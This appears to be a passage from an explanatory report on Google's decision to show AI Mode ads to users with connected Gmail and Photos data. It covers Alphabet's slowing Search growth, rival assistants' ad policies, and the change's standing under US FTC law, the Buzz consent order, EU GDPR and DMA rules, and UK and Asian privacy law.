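Exchange rates probably account for part of the slowdown. Their effect on Alphabet went from a gain of three points in the first quarter to an expected small loss in the third, while growth in Search revenue fell by seven points. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, had warned in July that the currency effect would fall mainly on Search and YouTube ads. Ashkenazi also pointed out that Search growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, which made the year-over-year comparison harder.

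On the October 28 call, Google added AI Mode to these reasons. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, cited "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode," meaning that Google earned less from searches there. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), a repost of an article from The Register, presents this as the cause of the slowdown. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads*, calls it one of the reasons, which fits better with what Ashkenazi had said in July. Google hasn't published AI Mode's revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of the slowdown it explains.

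Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that the slowdown came from slower growth in paid clicks. Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the average cost per click rose 4% in both periods, Rijo reports. The two third-quarter increases combine to give revenue growth of about 12%, the figure Alphabet reported.

Google said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but did not give the percentage (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). Meanwhile, clicks on ads were growing more slowly. This is what one would expect if more searches were happening in a place with fewer ads, or with ads that people click on less.

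Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading after the results, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). David Wagner of the investment firm Aptus Capital Advisors said that, with markets worried about AI hurting Google's main business, investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating." Alphabet's total revenue and earnings per share had also missed forecasts, so Search was not necessarily the only cause of the fall.

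Google also needs a lot of money for computers and buildings. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, mostly on servers and networking equipment. In the second quarter, capital spending had already exceeded the cash from its operations by $5.9 billion. Much of the new equipment serves Google's cloud customers, and revenue from them is growing far faster than revenue from search ads, but Search still brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue.

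### How more searches can bring slower growth

A company's revenue growth can slow even as its search growth speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary search earns it 10 cents on average and a search in its new AI service earns 4 cents.

| Invented figures | Ordinary searches | AI searches | Total searches | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $100.00 |
| Year 2 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | $110.00 |
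| Year 3 | 1,100 | 220 | 1,320 | $118.80 |

In the second year, searches and revenue both grow 10%. In the third, searches grow 20% but revenue grows only 8%, because all the new searches are AI searches, which earn less each. If they had also earned 10 cents each, revenue would have grown 20%.

In the example, whether the AI service loses the company money depends on what people would have done without it. An AI search that replaces an ordinary one loses the company 6 cents, while one that wouldn't otherwise have happened earns it 4 cents. The company is therefore worse off only if more than 40% of its AI searches replace ordinary ones.

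Schindler told investors that most AI Mode queries are "incremental," meaning they add to the total instead of replacing other searches. Pichai had made a similar claim in July. If it is true, AI Mode may well be adding to Google's revenue overall. But "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and in the example above the company would lose money at 55% and gain at 95%. People may also have otherwise taken some of these searches to ChatGPT, in which case Google gains even if it earns only a few cents from them.

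In July, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Fortune (2026) that strong growth in search advertising supported Google's claim that AI was adding to search and not replacing it. The October results weakened that evidence but didn't disprove the claim, since AI can increase the number of searches without increasing revenue much.

Schindler also gave a reason why AI Mode searches might earn less. Many are what marketers call upper-funnel queries, from people who are not yet ready to buy. Someone who asks how to make a small garden feel private may eventually buy a fence, but an advertiser will usually pay more to reach someone who types "cedar fence panels." He presented these early questions as a chance to reach people before they have decided what they want.

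Google's remedy is to show ads in AI Mode "to more users and more queries," in the words Rijo quotes. On the April call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth said ads had historically appeared on about 20% of Google searches and asked whether that share could rise. Schindler thought it could, because Gemini can find suitable ads for long, complicated searches that Google previously struggled to earn anything from.

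### What an ad-free group would cost

Schindler's phrase "more users" could include people with connected apps, but it could equally refer to people in the new countries that Google announced the same day. Excluding connected users would have cost Google little at first, when only paying subscribers in the United States could connect an app, but the cost would have risen as more people connected.

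In the third year, the invented company's AI service brings in $8.80. If a tenth of its AI searches come from people who use the personalized version and so see no ads, the company loses 88 cents, and its total revenue grows 7.2% instead of 8%. If half of them do, it loses $4.40 and total revenue grows only 4%.

Google hasn't said how many people have connected their apps, so the real cost could be between these two cases or below both. The cost also depends on who connects. People who go to the trouble of linking their email probably use AI Mode more than average, and Google encourages them to ask about trips and shopping, which advertisers value. If a tenth of users connected, they could therefore account for more than a tenth of the possible ad revenue.

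Google could have accepted this cost as the price of people's trust, or made up for it with subscriptions.

### Why connected data could make an ad worth more

Google could have ended the exemption without using anyone's email. It also gains from using connected data if that helps it choose ads people are more likely to click on.

Suppose someone asks AI Mode which coat to pack, and a flight confirmation in Gmail shows that the trip is to Chicago in March. If using that information doubled the chance of a click on an ad for windproof coats, Google would earn twice as much on average each time it showed the ad, at the same price per click. The coat maker might also bid more if its automated bidding system found that these clicks led to more sales.

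The email adds much less if the person types "coat for Chicago in March." AI Mode users already write long, detailed questions, so Google often has the information it needs without looking in an inbox. Connected data would be most useful for short or vague questions, such as "What should I pack?", and for facts people rarely think to type, such as the brand of their last coat.

Google has some evidence that personal information improves its ads, though not from AI Mode. In April Schindler said that new AI models were matching ads in Discover more closely to people's interests, and that Google was using people's history, intentions and surroundings to choose promoted places in Maps. Schindler said this work was making ads nearly 10% more relevant and that people were engaging with them more. But in these cases Google has no search to use. In AI Mode it has a question, an answer and often several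 earlier turns of the conversation, so knowing the person's history may add less. Google has published no figure for how much connected data improves an ad.

### Whether the slowdown caused the October decision

Weaker Search growth may have led Google to show AI Mode ads to people with connected apps, but no available source confirms it. The inference is based on Google's need for revenue, its promise to show these ads to more people, and the timing.

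The timing fits fairly well. The third quarter ended on September 30, and the new privacy policy took effect on October 16. Alphabet did not publish its results until October 28, but Google's executives would have known by mid-October that Search had slowed.

But Google was considering such ads before the slowdown. It hinted in March that ads might reach connected users, in a quarter when Search revenue grew 19%. It announced new ad formats for AI Mode in May, when growth was still strong. A change to a global privacy policy also probably takes more than two weeks to prepare. The slowdown may have made Google move sooner, but the idea probably didn't come from it.

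On Alphabet's calls with investors, executives haven't connected Personal Intelligence with advertising. In April Pichai described Personal Intelligence as a feature that led people to ask more personal questions, and left advertising to Schindler. In July Ron Josey, an analyst at Citi, asked how advertisers were using Google's "greater personalization and targeting." On Search, Schindler answered that Gemini had become better at understanding what people want and matching ads to it, but did not mention connected apps. This is weak evidence that connected apps were unimportant to Google's plans, because an executive might avoid the subject if it is sensitive.

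Google's commercial motive is easier to establish for AI Mode ads in general than for ads shown to Personal Intelligence users. If Google wants more AI Mode ads, it probably doesn't plan to exclude these users permanently, because they are a growing group of its keenest users.

### Google's own Gemini app

The Gemini app offers the same Personal Intelligence as AI Mode, but Google has so far treated ads there differently. In December 2025, Google denied a report in the trade magazine Adweek that ads would come to the app in 2026, and said it had no current plans for them. By March, Fox would not rule them out.

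Asked in April about ads in the Gemini app, Schindler said that Google was concentrating on AI Mode for now, but that a format that worked well there would transfer successfully to Gemini. Schindler added that ads had "always been a big part of scaling products to reach billions of people," but said Google was "not rushing anything here."

For now, Google relies on the app's free version to attract people and on subscriptions to bring in money. Alphabet had 350 million paid subscriptions across its services in the first quarter, though most of the demand was for YouTube and Google One, which sells storage and AI plans. The category that includes subscriptions, along with devices such as Pixel phones, brought in $12.4 billion, about a fifth as much as Search.

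"No current plans" describes only the present, as "right now" did in March. Schindler's remarks suggest that Google is using AI Mode to work out what ads in the app would look like.

### ChatGPT, Meta AI, Copilot and Claude

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic set out the main positions described here between 2023 and February 2026. Companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed by December 2026.

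OpenAI changed its position on ads in ChatGPT more openly than Google did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that ads would be a last resort and that he found something unsettling about combining them with AI. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a US test of ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest paid plan. The test began on February 9.

The ads in that test appeared below the answer with a label. OpenAI matched them to the subject of the conversation, and could also use past chats if the person allowed personalization. It said that advertisers would not see anyone's chats or influence the answers, and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. People could turn off personalization or pay for a more expensive plan without ads. Those on the free version could also turn off ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. These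 terms cover chats, but it is unclear whether email that someone connects to ChatGPT could also influence an ad. OpenAI was still showing ads at the start of the holiday shopping season, when Southern's count included ads in ChatGPT.

Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads shown outside the chat. It announced on October 1, 2025, that from December 16 it would use people's text and voice chats with Meta AI to personalize posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking and might later see ads for hiking boots. This resembles the case of the woman who asks about dinner in Chicago and sees a stroller ad a week later, except that Meta said plainly that it would do this.

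Meta said it would not use chats about religion, health, politics and certain other sensitive subjects for ads. The only way for people to keep their other chats from being used was not to talk to Meta AI, although they could still adjust the kinds of ads they saw. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

Microsoft has had ads in its assistant almost from the beginning. In March 2023, weeks after it launched the chatbot that later became Copilot, it said it was exploring ads in the chatbot's answers. Microsoft has long said in its privacy statement that it doesn't use people's email, documents, photos or other personal files to target ads. It also rules out using what they say in chats with other people, but this doesn't cover their chats with Copilot. People can turn off personalized ads in their Microsoft account, but they may still see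 ads related to the conversation. The rule about email and photos is similar to the one Google had until October 16.

Anthropic announced on February 4, 2026, that its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free. It said it would not put sponsored links beside conversations or let advertisers influence Claude's answers. Anthropic argued that people tell an assistant personal things and that ads would give the company a reason to steer them toward purchases. It also needed ads less than Google did, because it earned its money from subscriptions and business customers. It did not rule out changing the policy, but said it would explain why if it did.

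| Assistant | Are there ads? | Can chats or private files help to choose ads? | Can a user pay or opt out? | Date of the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Yes | Chats, and material from connected apps | Can disconnect apps and turn off ad personalization; no confirmed paid exemption | October 2026 |
| Gemini app | No | Google names only Search as a service that may use connected data for ads | No ads to avoid | April 2026 for ads; October 2026 for data |
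| ChatGPT | Yes, on the free and Go plans | Chats; unclear for connected email | Can pay for a plan without ads or turn off personalization | February 2026 |
| Meta AI | Its chats influence ads on Meta's other services | Chats | Cannot refuse the use of chats, except in places where the policy does not apply | December 2025 |
| Copilot | Yes | Chats are not ruled out; email, documents and photos are | Can turn off personalized ads; paid exemption unclear | 2023 onward |
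| Claude | No | No | No ads to avoid | February 2026 |

Of the companies compared here, only Google has clearly said it may use material from a person's email and photos to choose ads. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because it runs the most widely used email service and has had to write a rule about this. If another company's assistant can read someone's inbox through a connection to Gmail, that company's silence about using the email for ads is not a promise of better treatment.

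Google gives people more control than Meta does, since connecting an app is optional and people can disconnect one later. Meta gave people more warning, announcing its change more than two months ahead and saying it would notify users by email and in its apps. OpenAI also announced its ads, and the rules it intended to follow, several weeks before anyone saw them. Google's exception became widely known a week after it took effect, when a reporter noticed the new wording.

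## What the law asks of a change like this

In the United States, the main legal question about this change is whether Google misled people. European law also requires a company to have a valid ground for each use of personal data, so the same change could be unlawful there even if Google had described it accurately. The European question is still hypothetical because Google hasn't announced ads in AI Mode for any EU country.

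### Where people can have both connected apps and ads

After an expansion announced in Budaraju's *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (2025), people in many European countries could use AI Mode. It is less clear whether they can connect Gmail to it. According to jetstream.blog (2026), Google said on May 6 that it was extending Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to paying subscribers worldwide, but the blog doesn't say whether that included Europe. Google has left Europe out of a similar launch. Its AI agent Spark reached more than 160 countries in July but not the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and Google gave no reason, according to The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026).

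| Place | Can people connect Gmail to AI Mode? | Does AI Mode carry ads? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Unconfirmed | No launch announced |
| United Kingdom | Unconfirmed | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Yes | Yes, since October 28 |
| Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | No launch announced |

The exception in Google's privacy policy extends beyond AI Mode. Ads elsewhere in Search could raise the same legal questions in the EU if people there can connect Gmail.

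### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has used the same basic test for deception since 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. A literally true statement can still be deceptive if it leaves a false overall impression.

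The March statement would be a weak basis for a deception case. Google appears to have been telling the truth when it said connected users saw no ads, and the words "right now" indicated that this could change. The FTC also considers how a statement's intended audience would understand it, and the readers of a trade site for search marketers know that Google's ad tests change often. The statement was probably material, since some people would hesitate to connect an inbox if they expected ads. But the FTC would need more, such as evidence that Google had already decided in March to end the exemption, and no such evidence is public.

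Google's old privacy policy gives critics a stronger argument. Its rule against personalized ads based on Gmail, Drive or Photos didn't include the words "right now," and Google wrote it for ordinary users. The rule was also an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. But it would be difficult to show that the rule misled anyone, because Google seems to have followed it until the day it changed. Critics would have to argue that a reasonable person took "we don't" to mean "we won't, with anything you share while this policy is in force."

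Google has also long promised in its policy not to reduce people's rights under it without their explicit consent, and to give more prominent notice of significant changes. If those promises are still in the policy, they support the critics' case, because nobody has reported a prominent notice or a new request for consent. Google could reply that a limit on its own ads is not a user's right, and that people gave explicit consent when they connected an app.

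A deception case could also concern what Google tells people now. In the November pop-up that Schwartz reported, Google promised to safeguard people's information but, in the text quoted, did not mention ads. Someone deciding whether to connect an inbox would probably want to know about them. Google has a good defense if a later screen explains the ads clearly before the person connects, but a much weaker one if only a help page does, because the FTC doesn't generally accept that details elsewhere can correct a misleading impression.

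By the same reasoning, Google's assurance that ads are not based "directly" on the inbox could mislead people who never see the qualification on the help page.

### New rules for old data

In a February 2024 blog post, the FTC warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to adopt "more permissive data practices" and tell people only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to a privacy policy, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The agency cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course. It had charged Gateway with changing its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with other companies.

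The post is guidance, and courts don't have to follow it. The FTC also published it under a chair who left in January 2025. But the agency took a similar position in a 2012 privacy report, where it recommended that companies get people's express consent before using their data in a way materially different from what the companies had said when collecting it.

Google's new practice is more permissive than the old one. Whether Google introduced it surreptitiously is debatable. The company dates each version of its policy and publishes comparisons that mark the changes, but the press took a week to notice this one.

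Whether the change is retroactive depends on which data Google uses. Take the man whose email helped AI Mode suggest restaurants in June. If Google now uses that saved answer to choose ads, it is applying the October policy to data from before October, which is close to what the FTC warned about. A hotel confirmation that arrives in December is different because Google receives it under the new policy. Most of his inbox is harder to classify because the emails arrived before October 16, but AI Mode selects and reads them only when he asks a question.

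Google's best answer is that the new rule applies only from now on. It affects only people who have shared their data and keep using Search, and they can disconnect their apps whenever they like. This is reasonable for people who knew about the change, but less convincing for those who connected their apps earlier and never heard about it.

The FTC could also call the change unfair instead of deceptive, but it would have to show that the change causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. Google would say that a more relevant restaurant ad doesn't injure anyone. Critics could point to the loss of confidentiality, or to an ad that reveals something private to anyone else looking at the screen.

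### The Google Buzz order

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek penalties from a company that violates an FTC order. Google has been under such an order since 2011 because it used Gmail data for a new purpose.

On February 9, 2010, Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail and used people's email contacts to fill it. Its privacy policy at the time said that it would ask for consent before using information for a different purpose, but according to the FTC, it didn't ask. Some people who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway, and the option to turn Buzz off did not fully remove them. Google did not tell others clearly enough that the list of people they emailed most would become public by default. Thousands complained, some because Buzz had exposed contacts who included former spouses, patients,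 employers or competitors.

Google settled the charges in March 2011, and the order became final that October. The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) explains each part of the order and notes that it covers all of Google's products, not only Gmail or Buzz.

| Part | What Google must do | Bearing on the new ads |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not misrepresent the privacy or confidentiality of people's information | Covers Google's privacy policy, help pages and pop-ups |
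| II | Give clear notice and get express consent before sharing information with third parties in a way that contradicts what it said when it collected the information | Probably doesn't apply, because Google says advertisers don't receive the content |
| III | Run a privacy program that identifies and controls the risks of new and existing products | Google should have assessed the risks of the change |
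| IV | Get an independent assessment of that program every two years | An assessor could examine the change |
| V | Keep widely distributed privacy statements for three years and certain privacy complaints for six months | The FTC could ask to see them |

With both Buzz and the new ads, Google took information that people had given it for email and used it for something else. But Buzz made private contacts public and enrolled people who had said no, while a person's email affects ads in AI Mode only if they have connected it. Disconnecting also works better than the button for turning off Buzz did, though Google can still use the answers it has already saved.

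Part II would have helped connected users most, but it covers only the sharing of information, and Google chooses the ads itself. If it also covered new uses of data within Google, the company would have had to give everyone with a connected inbox a clear notice and get their consent again. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, thought Part II was too broad even as written. He objected that it would apply to any change in any Google product for 20 years, and that it required people to opt in when Google had promised only to ask for consent.

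A case under the order would therefore probably rely on Part I. The FTC would still have the difficulty of identifying a misleading statement, as in an ordinary deception case. The advantage is the possible penalty, which in 2011 was up to $16,000 for each violation and has since risen with inflation.

The FTC has enforced Part I against Google once, also over advertising. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings would block Google's tracking cookies, small files that record people's browsing. The FTC alleged that Google overrode those settings and used the cookies to target ads. In November 2012, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $22.5 million settlement in which Google denied any violation (*Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*).

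The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog told the court that the $22.5 million fine was far too small. It calculated that the maximum penalty would exceed $3 billion even if only one in a thousand Safari users had seen Google's assurance. The FTC replied that the fine was the largest any company had paid for violating one of its orders, and that the agency had not alleged that the cookies earned Google significant revenue. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Google's Search business takes in $22.5 million in about 47 minutes.

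The Safari case was easier to prove than one about connected data would be, because Google's assurance to Safari users was allegedly false while they were relying on it. With Gmail, as far as anyone knows, Google changed its rule before it began using email for ads.

An earlier challenge was more like the present one. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC in its *Request for Investigation and Imposition of Fines and other Remedies* (2012) to treat a planned change to Google's privacy policy as a violation of the Buzz order. The petition doesn't seem to have led to a penalty. The FTC later listed Google's past privacy lapses in its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2025), filed in the government's antitrust case against Google over search. It included Buzz, the Safari cookies and the collection of children's data on YouTube, but not the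 2012 policy change. The FTC also confirmed that the Buzz order remains in force until October 13, 2031.

### Purpose limitation and consent in the European Union

Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not use it in ways that are incompatible with them. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company must consider how closely it is linked to the original one, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences of the new use for those people, and any safeguards.

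If Google brought these ads to Germany, the link between the original purpose and the new one would be fairly close in one respect, because the ad appears beside an answer based partly on the person's email. Google could also point to safeguards, since advertisers never see the email. The other factors count against Google. People connected Gmail to get better answers, under a policy that ruled out such ads, and an inbox can contain almost anything about a person's life. A regulator would probably find the new purpose incompatible with the original one, in which case Google would need people's consent.

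Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. One click on "Connect" that covers both answers and ads may not be specific enough, because the regulation favors separate consent for separate purposes. A click from before October 16 would not even be informed consent to ads, because Google's policy at the time ruled out using people's email for them.

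The GDPR also lets companies use data without consent when their legitimate interests outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Google might rely on this, but the EU's Court of Justice largely rejected the argument for Facebook in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that people who use a free social network can't reasonably expect the company to personalize ads with their data without their consent. Google could say that someone who connects an inbox to a search engine expects more personalization than someone browsing Facebook, but that person presumably expects it in the answers rather than in the ads.

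The rules are stricter for data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, which a company usually needs explicit consent to use. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveals such facts indirectly. Receipts from a kosher butcher could therefore count as data about religion, even if Google never labels anyone as Jewish. If an answer mentioned kosher restaurants because of those receipts, matching an ad to it would be risky for Google in the EU.

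An inbox also contains messages from friends, relatives and colleagues who have not connected their own accounts, and the inbox's owner can't consent on their behalf to the use of their data.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets extra rules for the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Under one of these rules, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services unless the person has been given a specific choice and has given consent that meets the GDPR's standard. Google Search is a designated service. The European Commission decided in 2023 not to designate Gmail, but the rule covers combining Search data with data from any other service the company runs, including Gmail.

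Google can reasonably say that Personal Intelligence already offers this choice, since people have to opt in. But a single opt-in covers both answers and ads, which weakens this defense. Under the Act, people who refuse should get a less personalized but equivalent service, and someone who wants their email used for answers but not for ads seems to have no such option.

The Commission enforced the rule in April 2025, when it fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between accepting personalized ads and paying for a subscription. Google's offer is less harsh than Meta's was, because people who refuse can still use AI Mode for free.

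If someone refuses or withdraws consent, the Act also bars the gatekeeper from repeating the request for the same purpose more than once in a year. Google would therefore be taking a risk in the EU if it showed pop-ups like those from November again to people who had recently declined.

### The right to object in the United Kingdom

UK law gives people an absolute right to object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing. A company that receives an objection must stop, whatever its reasons for continuing. The right also covers profiling for direct marketing, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Companies must tell people about the right clearly and separately from other information.

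The main uncertainty is whether an online ad counts as direct marketing, which UK law defines as advertising directed to particular individuals. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, sued Meta for refusing to stop targeting ads at her on Facebook. Meta argued that it aimed ads at groups, not individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, supported O'Carroll's view that the ads were direct marketing, and in March 2025 Meta settled by agreeing to stop targeting ads at her. The settlement doesn't bind other companies, but Google would now find it hard to claim that personalized ads fall outside the right to object to direct marketing.

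Google could still argue that an ad like the one for the Chicago steakhouse is contextual, because Google matched the ad to the answer. A woman in Leeds who saw such an ad could reply that Google had to read her email to write that answer, so it used her data to choose the ad. Her argument seems stronger, but no court or regulator appears to have decided the point.

If she is right and she objects, Google would have to stop using her email for ads but could keep using it for answers. Google's settings don't clearly offer that choice.

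### Singapore, Malaysia and other parts of Asia

Singapore and Malaysia are the clearest examples outside the United States of countries where people can both connect Gmail and see ads in AI Mode. In Singapore, a company generally has to tell people about a new purpose and get their consent before using their data for it. In Malaysia, people can require a company to stop using their data for direct marketing. It is unclear whether Google has started using connected data for ads in either country.

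*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes rules elsewhere in the region but doesn't assess how they would apply. In Taiwan, a company that uses personal data for marketing has to offer the person a way to object the first time it does so, and stop if they object. South Korea's regulator proposed in 2024 to let advertisers use data about people's online behavior without consent if the data can't identify anyone. Google would struggle to meet that condition with data from a named person's inbox.

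### Complaints, lawsuits and regulators

As of November 1, the same article had found no public response to the change from advocacy groups or data protection authorities. No complaint, lawsuit or regulator's statement about these ads appears to have become public in the following month. Regulators may be asking questions in private.

Google faces several other legal disputes over its AI services. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint adds evidence to an existing EU investigation, where fines could be up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. On December 1, several law firms and advocacy groups sued Google over AI features in its products for schools (Tech Justice Law, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*). Neither case is about ads based on connected data.

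In a closer case, the plaintiffs accused Google of secretly turning on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet in October 2025, giving it access to private messages unless people found the setting to turn it off (Claims Journal, 2025). A federal judge in California dismissed the case in July 2026 but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what future harm they might face. They filed an amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

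Anyone who sued over the new ads could run into the same problem, because they would have to show that Google used their email to choose an ad, and only Google has the records. They would also have connected Gmail themselves, whereas the plaintiffs in the Gemini case say Google turned the feature on for them.

The lack of a case so far is weak evidence that none will come. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the FTC shortly after Google launched Buzz, and the agency took more than a year to announce its settlement.
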